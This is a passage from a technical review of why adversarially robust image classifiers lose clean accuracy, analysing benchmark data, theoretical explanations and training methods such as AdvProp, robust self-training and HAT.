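| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 of 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The CIFAR-100 figure of −17.47 seems to rely partly on a wrong baseline. Bunzel lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its stand-in, a WideResNet-40-8. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries use a WideResNet-70-16, alone or as part of a larger system. If all nine have the wrong baseline, replacing it with 80.75% brings the mean gap to about −14.0, close to the −13.96 for exact matches, which is therefore the safer figure.

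The ImageNet matches are exact, but some architectures' baselines use an older training recipe, even though weights from an improved recipe were available. A newer recipe would probably raise the baseline and widen the gap.

The averages also include failed defences. Five CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have robust accuracy below 8%, so they lost clean accuracy without gaining much protection. One of them, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean and 1.35% robust accuracy, is 2.18 points below its vanilla baseline, the smallest gap among the exact L-infinity matches on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 10 million generated images is a more useful example. It is 2.31 points below its baseline, with 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. The largest gap to the best vanilla model is 54.77 points, for a five-layer network with a certified defence. Removing the five failed defences would change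 the mean clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so they distort the extremes more than the average.

Some figure captions in VanillaBench contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, though the mean is 87.49%. The tables are more reliable, since their CIFAR-10 averages for 2023 and 2024 match the individual scores on RobustBench.

### The most robust models

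The ten most robust models in each ranking lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. The baseline for this loss is the median clean accuracy of vanilla models labelled as using no extra data.

| Images and budget | Mean clean accuracy, top ten | Mean gap to best vanilla model | Mean gap to median vanilla model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 |
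| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 |

More robust models do not always have lower clean accuracy. In the scaling experiments, generated images and larger networks raised both robustness and clean accuracy. The two models with the highest clean accuracy in the first row, just over 95%, are hybrids that combine a robust network with an ordinary one.

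VanillaBench ranks models by AutoAttack, which overstates the robustness of some of them. A stronger attack lowers the robust accuracy that RobustBench reports for the top CIFAR-10 model, which uses MeanSparse, from 75.28% to 73.10%. The network it was built on scores 73.71%, so MeanSparse did not improve robustness here either. Another model in the top ten drops from 71.28% to 64.20%. Ranking by these corrected scores would lower the average clean accuracy of the top ten by only 0.13 points.

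### Has the cost fallen over time?

Bunzel also averaged the clean accuracy of robust models by year of publication. Each gap below is the difference between a year's average and the clean accuracy of the best vanilla model published by that year.

| Year | CIFAR-10 L-infinity, mean clean accuracy | Gap | ImageNet, mean clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | −6.43 | – | – |
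| 2019 | 86.99% | −12.38 | 62.56% | −24.98 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | −14.94 | 60.25% | −29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | −11.11 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | −12.00 | 72.64% | −18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | −6.34 | 75.88% | −15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | −8.08 | 77.35% | −13.65 |

The gap has narrowed since 2020 on both collections, but some of the yearly changes are misleading. The 2018 average comes from one network, Mądry's, and that year's best vanilla score, 93.57%, is too low, since an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 had reached 96.00% in 2016. Some older entries are no longer on the leaderboard, and Bunzel warns that the CIFAR baselines are based on only 20 to 22 models.

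Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 appears to fall in 2024 because the mix of models changed. All four robust models from 2023 used at least 10 million generated images. Of the ten from 2024, three used none and had clean accuracies of 85% to 87%. The other seven averaged 93.7%, slightly higher than the 2023 models.

VanillaBench includes no robust model newer than 2024. Huang's best CIFAR-10 network, from 2026, has 95.13% clean accuracy, which narrows the gap with the best vanilla model to 4.37 points. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe some loss of clean accuracy as inevitable when making vision-language models robust.

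### Attack budget and number of classes

Models trained to resist a smaller attack budget generally lose less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the mean gap for exact matches is 7.92 points at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 4.04 at an L2 budget of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar gap of 4.4 points at the same L2 budget when they trained a ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training.

The L-infinity budget is 4/255 for the ImageNet models, half the budget for the CIFAR models. The average ImageNet gap of 8.52 points therefore probably understates how much clean accuracy ImageNet models would lose at the CIFAR budget.

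The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the number of classes. Wang's group trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, each with many generated images. According to RobustBench, clean accuracy is 92.44% on CIFAR-10, 3.56 points below the vanilla baseline, and 72.58% on CIFAR-100, 8.17 points below. The loss is more than twice as large with 100 classes.

The error rate grows proportionally more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it rises from 4.00% to 7.56%, or 1.9 times the original. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 19.25% to 27.42%, or 1.4 times. CIFAR-100 still loses more percentage points, partly because an ordinary network already misclassifies many of its images. It also has fewer real photographs per class, so this comparison can't separate the effect of having more classes from that of having less data for each.

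### Some classes lose more than others

Average accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 for ten epochs against ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255. They measured the error rate in each of the 1,000 classes.

| Network | Mean error, clean images | Spread between classes | Mean error under PGD | Spread between classes under PGD |
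|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 15.65 points | 94.06% | 4.71 points |
| Adversarially trained | 32.17% | 17.78 points | 70.32% | 15.77 points |

Adversarial training makes error rates on clean images more uneven across classes, as measured by the standard deviation of those rates. The same happened when Amerehi and Healy used a corrected set of ImageNet labels, where the standard deviation rose from 12.78 to 15.24 points, so labelling mistakes don't explain the increase.

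However, the mean error on clean images rose by 54%, while the spread of error rates across classes rose by only 14%. Some increase in spread is expected when errors become more common, because class error rates that were close to zero can then vary more. The study shows that clean accuracy falls more for some classes than others, but not that the classes with the most errors to begin with always lose the most accuracy.

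Under attack, the ordinary network fails almost equally on every class, while the adversarially trained network is much more accurate on some classes than on others. Its average robust accuracy of about 30% is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on any particular class.

Amerehi and Healy tried to reduce the problem by adding a second label, weighted 0.03, to mark images the attack had changed. Clean error fell to 26.69% and the spread to 16.76 points, both still worse than in the ordinary network. They also report that error under PGD fell to 32.70%, which would mean a robust accuracy of 67.30%. This is hard to believe, because the top ImageNet model in VanillaBench scores 62.12% with a much larger network and about half the attack budget. They measured robustness only with PGD, so the result should at least be tested with AutoAttack.

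### Using adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy

Adversarial examples can also make a network more accurate on ordinary images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) designed AdvProp for this purpose in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They suspected that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy because clean and attacked images need different batch normalisation settings. ACL uses separate settings to handle the same mismatch.

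For example, a channel might average 0 for clean images and 2 for attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Batch normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so a typical clean value becomes −0.71 and a typical attacked value becomes 0.71. With separate settings for each group, both become 0, and later layers receive clean and attacked values in the same range.

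AdvProp trains on each batch in four steps:

1. Attack the clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation settings.
2. Pass the clean images through the network with the main settings.
3. Pass the attacked images through the same network with the auxiliary settings.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

Everything except the normalisation layers is shared. The auxiliary settings add about 0.5% to the number of weights in a large network during training, and the finished model uses only the main settings.

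The table compares AdvProp with adversarial training that uses the same mixture of clean and attacked images but shares normalisation settings between them. The attacks have a budget of 4/255.

| ImageNet network | Vanilla clean accuracy | Change with shared settings | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
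| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

In a later re-implementation, *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found a slightly larger gain of 0.8 points for ResNet-50.

Xie and colleagues also tested EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered by size from B0 to B7. AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. Separate settings contributed little to this gain, since B7 reached 85.1% when trained on the same mixture with shared settings. Large EfficientNets can apparently handle both clean and adversarial images without separate settings, but even the largest ResNet in the table could not.

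The best attack strength also depends on the size of the network. AdvProp raised the smallest EfficientNet's accuracy from 77.3% to 77.6% with an attack budget of 1/255, but lowered it to 77.1% with a budget of 4/255. The largest network gained more from stronger attacks and reached 85.3% with a budget of 6/255.

Training needs clean images to preserve clean accuracy. When Xie's group trained the medium-sized EfficientNet-B3 only on adversarial examples, its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% under standard training. Switching to clean images for the last part of training recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 points lost.

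AdvProp also improved accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, but the study does not report accuracy under attack. There is little reason to expect that accuracy to be high, because the network uses its main settings after training, and training never penalises it for misclassifying attacked images under those settings.

### A small gain when data are scarce

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit with a very different attack in *Shapes are not enough*, a particle physics study. They trained a small network to distinguish simulated Higgs boson events from background events, using 30 measurements per event. Their attack causes misclassifications while keeping the distribution of each measurement across the dataset, and the correlations between measurements, close to the original.

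To make data scarce, they cut the training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000. They trained a network on these, attacked the training events, and added the successful adversarial examples to the set, which at most doubled its size. They then trained a new network from scratch on the combined set.

AUROC on clean test events rose by about one percentage point on average, and the new network did better in all ten runs. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Higgs event a higher score than a randomly chosen background event, so this is not a one-point gain in accuracy. The study has no control with random changes to the same events, and some of the benefit may come from more varied training data, whether or not the changes are adversarial.

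Bechtle and colleagues tested robustness on separate networks trained with the full dataset. The attack changed about 70% of predictions without adversarial training and between 15% and 20% with it. But most of these adversarial examples came from other networks with the same architecture and different weights, which made them easier to resist than a white-box attack. The team had started with white-box attacks and found it very hard to build networks that could resist them.

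AdvProp and the physics study both train on adversarial examples as well as clean ones, and the extra examples seem to help mainly by reducing overfitting. Neither shows that the networks with better clean performance can withstand a white-box attack. Goodfellow's MNIST network improved both on clean digits and under FGSM, but it showed a warning sign of gradient masking, so it is only a partial exception.

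## Why does robustness cost clean accuracy?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and the evidence does not yet settle how much each contributes. The most accurate classifier may have to rely on features that an attacker can reverse. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist, but current training methods may fail to find it. Training sets may be too small. Or the perturbation budget may be so large that some changes within it alter the correct answer. The TRADES formula splits robust error into natural and boundary error, but it doesn't explain why reducing one should increase the other, so it doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

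### A conflict built into the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two types of feature:

- one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
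- d weak features, which are random numbers with an average of η × y and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But most of the noise cancels in the average of all 10,000, which is centred on 0.03 × y with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

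An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03 for an example labelled +1. This reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The attack cannot reverse the sign of the reliable feature, because that would take a change of more than 1.

Tsipras and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to every possible classifier:

1. On clean examples, the weak features follow the pattern of the true class. The reliable feature agrees with them 95% of the time and contradicts them 5% of the time.
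2. The attack makes the weak features follow the pattern of the opposite class. An attacked example whose reliable feature is right therefore looks exactly like a clean example of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong.
3. A classifier can't distinguish the two, so it is right about the attacked examples exactly as often as it is wrong about the clean ones.

Let a be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose reliable feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Then

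clean error = 0.95a + 0.05b

robust accuracy ≤ 0.95b + 0.05a

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a clean error of 0.01. It does best under attack if all its errors fall on examples whose reliable feature is wrong, so that a is 0 and b is 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. Its robust accuracy is then at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general,

robust accuracy ≤ clean error × p/(1 − p)

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy, with p at 0.95 |
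|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% on both clean and robust accuracy. Above 95%, each extra point of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by at least 19 points. More data can't change this, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the problem.

### Do real images resemble this problem?

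The proof requires robust features that are sometimes wrong and fragile features that can compensate for those errors. If p were 1, the conflict would disappear. There is good evidence that images contain useful fragile features, since Ilyas and colleagues trained networks almost entirely on such features and the networks still classified ordinary photographs. It is much less clear that robust features alone are insufficient to identify a photograph's class.

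Tsipras's group looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label was weaker than a threshold that depended on the attack budget. When the group used ordinary training on only the most informative pixels and then added less informative ones, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

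The published accuracies for the adversarially trained version are 70.05% on clean test digits and 74.65% under attack. These figures must contain a mistake, because robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. The pattern in the weights doesn't depend on them.

On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet had 92.20% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. This fits the theory, since a bigger budget lets the attacker reverse more features, but the other explanations also predict a larger drop in accuracy at bigger budgets.

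*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. According to one of its fitted curves, the L-infinity change that an attack needs falls from about 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy to about 0.016 for one with 80%. But these networks also differ in design, so accuracy itself may not be the cause.

People recognise objects accurately and small pixel changes don't fool them, so one could object that a robust and accurate classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may owe their accuracy to fragile features and lose some of it when training stops them from using those features.

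### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict. They measured the L-infinity distance between each image and the nearest training image of a different class. The table compares the smallest distances they found with twice the attack budget.

| Image collection | Twice the attack budget | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
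|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.180 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.812 | 0.737 |

The figures leave out a handful of faulty images, such as duplicates with different labels. All the distances are more than twice the budget, as robust classification requires. If two images of different classes were closer than that, an attacker could change both into the same image, and any label the classifier gave it would be wrong for one of the originals.

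Yang and colleagues proved that separation is also sufficient. A classifier with access to every possible image of every class could assign an input to the class containing the nearest one. A CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. An attack with a budget of 0.031 moves it at most 0.031 from its own class and leaves it at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still classifies it correctly.

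The proof is correct, but it concerns all possible images, while the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang's group acknowledge this and argue that if very similar images from different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in the test set, where high accuracy and robustness should still both be possible.

A bigger problem is that the separation test is very easy to pass. An L-infinity distance of 0.212 means only that two images differ by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 values, which is unsurprising for two different photographs.

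Data from Tsipras's artificial problem would pass the test too. With 10,000 weak features, two examples will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one, while twice the attack budget is only 0.12. Yet no classifier for that problem can combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy. The classes in that problem do overlap, as Yang and colleagues point out, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. But a finite sample wouldn't reveal the overlap, so their measurements can't rule out a similar conflict in real images.

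They also trained ordinary network designs with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, one such network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images, so a network of normal size can represent a classifier that is accurate and robust on the whole test set. This result is only weak evidence that training could find a classifier that works on new images, since large networks can memorise even random labels.

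### Why training might miss a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues considered two reasons why adversarial training fails to find a suitable classifier, if one exists. The network's outputs might change too quickly as the input changes, or the network might learn behaviour that works on the training images but not on new ones.

They measured the first by searching near each test image for the largest ratio of change in the outputs to change in the input. On CIFAR-10, this ratio averaged 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after Mądry's adversarial training, and 13 after TRADES with β at 6. Adversarial training makes the outputs much more stable, but the difficulty seems to be carrying this stability over to new images, as the next table shows.

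| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β at 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The adversarially trained network is almost perfectly accurate and highly robust on its training images. Nearly all of its loss in clean accuracy is on test images.

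To reduce this overfitting, Yang's group tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES at a β of 6, dropout raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.83% to 93.46% and robust accuracy from 58.12% to 63.24%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy barely changed, from 84.46% to 84.69%, and robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. Robust accuracy was measured against ten-step PGD, and each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may not be reliable.

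The SVHN result also shows that overfitting does not fully explain the loss of clean accuracy. With dropout, the TRADES network's clean accuracy was less than half a point lower on test images than on training images. The network was still 3.2 points less accurate on test images than an ordinary network with dropout, which scored 96.66%. The robust network no longer fitted its training images as well as the ordinary one did.

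### How correct examples can make a model worse

When an attack doesn't change what an image shows, the examples that adversarial training adds are correctly labelled, yet they can still make a model less accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this can happen even when a perfect classifier exists and every label is right, because the extra examples are too few to determine the whole classification rule.

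They studied linear regression, in which a model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Here is a version of their example with numbers filled in. An input has three measurements, A, B and C, and the true rule is

output = 4A + 0B + 4C

The training set contains one example, with A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, so its output is 4. Many rules fit this example. The learner chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and its weights are 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C.

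We now add an altered version of the example, with A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, whose correct output is still 4. The weights on A and B must therefore add up to 4, but the example doesn't determine how to divide the total. The smallest weights that fit are 2 and 2. The weight on A has moved closer to its true value of 4, but the weight on B has moved away from its true value of 0.

Whether this helps depends on how much each measurement varies in ordinary inputs. If the measurements vary independently around zero, and the weight on C is right, then

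clean error = (average of A²) × (error in A's weight)² + (average of B²) × (error in B's weight)²

If A² and B² both average 1, the extra example reduces the clean error from 16 to 8. If A² averages 1 but B² averages 10, the example raises the clean error from 16 to 44, because choosing small weights divided the total wrongly between A and B, and an error in the weight on B now counts ten times as much.

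Robust self-training, the method that Carmon's group used to learn from unlabelled photographs, fixes this. The model trained on the original example first predicts outputs for many unlabelled inputs. A new model must then fit the two labelled examples and give the same output for an input and its altered version. Among the models that meet these conditions, training selects the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the original model's. B varies a lot across those inputs, so any weight on B would change the predictions greatly, and the new model therefore puts most of the total weight on A.

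| Training, when B² averages 10 | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Original and altered examples | 2 | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| Robust self-training | 3.64 | 0.36 | 4 | 1.45 |

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, a model trained with robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model. Its robust error also equals its clean error, so there is no trade-off in this setting.

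Image networks are far more complicated, but by analogy, adversarial training forces a network to fit small variations around each photograph, and with limited data this may distort the broader patterns it learns. The results on CIFAR-10 partly support this explanation. The table uses a WideResNet-28-10 and a 20-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
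|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, with the same unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robustness lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without unlabelled images. With them, the drop is 4.6 points between two networks trained on the same images. Unlike in the linear problem, some of the drop remains. For smaller budgets, however, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training on the labelled images at every training-set size tested.

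Other kinds of robustness may not reduce clean accuracy. Raghunathan's group trained a smaller network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image, using the most harmful of ten random changes to each photograph. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under rotation and shift attacks rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised these scores to 95.8% and 75.1%. Ordinary photographs vary in position and angle, which probably explains why learning to ignore such changes also helps on clean images.

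### When the correct answer changes within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a change within the budget can alter the correct answer. The arguments so far are based on the assumption that it cannot. A model is too sensitive if it changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same, as in an ordinary evasion attack, and too invariant if it keeps its answer when the correct answer changes.

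Suppose a change of size 0.3 can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while a different change of size 0.4 leaves it clearly a 3. A model that is robust only to changes up to 0.25 may misclassify the image that is still a 3. A model that is robust up to 0.4 must classify the new 5 as a 3. No single size limit rules out both mistakes. A better measure of distance could, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

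They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar training digit of another class, shifting and rotating it slightly to improve the match. It then changed the original towards that digit as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. The researchers asked 40 people to classify the results and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

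| L-infinity budget | Successful changes, made by the program | Successful changes, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested the images on a network with a certified defence, which guarantees at least 87% robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network's label matched the original label 96% of the time, but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's label 12% of the time. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but under it an answer is correct whenever it matches the original label, even if people now see a different digit.

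Greater robustness made this problem worse. On the images that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and Mądry's adversarially trained network never did. Tramèr's group also found that networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Adding rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

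Tramèr and colleagues point out that these mistakes do not necessarily reduce clean accuracy. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and the test set may not contain any image like the altered ones. A network can also score well by using features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify 8s in MNIST and remains useful under a perturbation budget of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

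To explain the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, this account must also explain how training on attacked images leads to mistakes on clean ones. Attacked images keep their original labels in training, so images like Bartoldson's dog-like horse may teach the network that dog-like features can indicate a horse. The network may then misclassify more real dogs. The images that Bartoldson's group judged invalid suggest that attacks at 8/255 sometimes change what an image shows, although the CIFAR-10 examples that Tramèr's group cite use much larger budgets, of 25/255 and 32/255. The evidence so far doesn't show how much training on such images reduces clean accuracy.

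### Adding blank pixels to an image

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised clean accuracy and observed the effect on robustness. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of pixels with a constant value. In their main experiment, each side became five times as long, so 24 of every 25 pixels were constant. When they trained a ResNet-18 on these images without adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%.

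Bai and colleagues argue that the network traded robustness for accuracy. The inserted pixels never vary during training, so training does not discourage the network from reacting strongly to changes in them. An attacker who can change them can then easily alter the prediction. To test this, the researchers attacked the enlarged images at a budget of 8/255, then reset the inserted pixels to their original value before classification.

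| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 90.47% | 0.01% |
| Enlarged images | 95.63% | 0.00% |
| Enlarged images, inserted pixels reset after the attack | 95.63% | 86.25% |

The first two rows do not show a trade-off. The original network had essentially no robustness to lose, so a drop from 0.01% to 0.00% does not show whether higher accuracy reduces robustness.

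The 86.25% also doesn't show that the network is robust to changes in the real pixels, because the attack didn't account for the reset and used much of its budget on pixels that the reset would restore. An adaptive attacker would use the whole budget on the real pixels. Bai and colleagues state that they assume an attacker who ignores the reset, and that they are studying the network's geometry rather than proposing an unbeatable defence.

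Their own tests with other image sizes also weaken the explanation. When they only doubled the length of each side, clean accuracy was 95.13%, nearly as high as before, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% even after the reset. Attacks on that network must have worked through the real pixels, so it gained almost the same clean accuracy even though its weakness was not confined to the inserted pixels. Bai's group attribute the difference to how the inserted pixels line up with the network's first layer, which moves across the image two pixels at a time.

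The gain in clean accuracy may also have a simpler cause. Because the first layer halves the width and height of its input, a larger image gives the later layers a finer grid. Enlarging the images by repeating their real pixels would test this. Studying the trade-off itself would require starting with an adversarially trained network, which has some robustness to lose.

### How to tell the explanations apart

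The effect of more training data should be the most informative evidence about why robustness reduces clean accuracy. As the training set grows, the loss of clean accuracy will level off above zero if robustness and clean accuracy inherently conflict, and will eventually disappear if the cause is a shortage of data.

Published results conflict on whether more training data reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled photographs. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when they were plentiful. Both findings could be right. In a theoretical study by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan's group cite, the loss first grows and then shrinks to nothing as data increases, provided the perturbations are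 small. If the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data. Min and colleagues checked these trends only in simulations.

Generated images allow a better test, because they can extend the training set far beyond 50,000 photographs. They have considerably reduced the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a shortage of data causes much of it. To measure what remains, researchers would need to train the same large network on the same images with and without adversarial training, then repeat the comparison with increasingly large sets of images. Even then, a generator trained on 50,000 photographs can't supply all the information that new photographs would.

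Researchers could test whether the perturbation budget is too large by having people label the attacked training images. They could then remove the images that people no longer assign to the original class, or reduce the budget for them, and compare the result with making the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen images. If clean accuracy recovers more than it does with the random images, wrong labels were part of the cause. If it doesn't, the drop in accuracy must have another cause.

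An inherent conflict is harder to test for, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. One test is to collect the clean images that an ordinary network classifies correctly and a robust one gets wrong, then ask people to classify them at the same low resolution. If people find them easy, the images probably contain enough robust information, and the robust network has not learned to use it. If people also get them wrong, the ordinary network may be relying on fragile features that have no robust substitute, as in Tsipras's artificial problem.

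## Can the loss of clean accuracy be reduced?

Researchers can reduce the loss, but changing the training objective alone usually recovers only one or two percentage points of clean accuracy. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover more, but both networks must process every input. Training on generated data raises both clean and robust accuracy, and it has reduced the loss the most on CIFAR-10.

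### Moving along the trade-off curve or shifting it

Many training methods have a setting, such as β in TRADES, that trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Training models with different values of this setting gives a curve of clean and robust accuracies. Changing the setting only moves a model along this curve, while a better method shifts the curve so that a model with the same clean accuracy is more robust.

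When a paper reports only one pair of accuracies, it can be hard to tell whether its method improved the trade-off or just gave up some robustness for clean accuracy. Suppose a new method reaches 84.5% clean and 49.0% robust accuracy on the network that Zhang's group used to test TRADES. Compared with TRADES at a β of 5 (81.72% clean and 50.64% robust), the new method gains 2.8 points of clean accuracy and loses only 1.6 points of robustness. But TRADES also reached 85.22% clean and 48.22% robust accuracy at a β of 2, and 83.82% and 49.67% at a β of 3. A straight line between those two results passes almost exactly through the new method's result, so lowering β would have done just as well.

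The fairest test of a new method is to adjust the older method until the two have the same clean accuracy, then compare their robust accuracy on the same network, data and attack. If a paper doesn't do this, the next best evidence is that the new method improves both clean and robust accuracy over a well-tuned baseline.

A higher average of clean and robust accuracy doesn't by itself show that a method is better, because tuning the same method can also raise the average. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy as a measure of robustness. In Zhang's experiments, changing only β, from 0.1 to 3, raised this kind of average from 58.9% to 66.7%.

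Sournac's group found that several adversarial training methods improved robust accuracy but made the model's confidence a worse guide to its mistakes. A system that rejects its least certain predictions would then let more errors through. Neither clean nor robust accuracy measures this problem.

### Excessive margin

The margin is the distance from an image to the decision boundary. A robust model needs a margin at least as large as the perturbation budget. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that adversarial training makes the margin unnecessarily large in some of the directions an attack would take, and that this reduces clean accuracy.

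Suppose the budget is 8 and training pushes the boundary 20 away from a photograph of a cat, towards the dog class. The network will then misclassify a real dog 15 away in that direction. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method, HAT, adds deliberately mislabelled "helper" examples. Training on a helper placed 16 from the cat and labelled "dog" helps move the boundary back to between 8 and 16. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a similar problem and also aims for a moderate margin.

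*Helper-based Adversarial Training*, the page accompanying Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code, lists a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy. In *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same architecture reached 82.92% and 46.74% with ordinary adversarial training. The helper-based method therefore seems to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but the two groups' training settings may differ.

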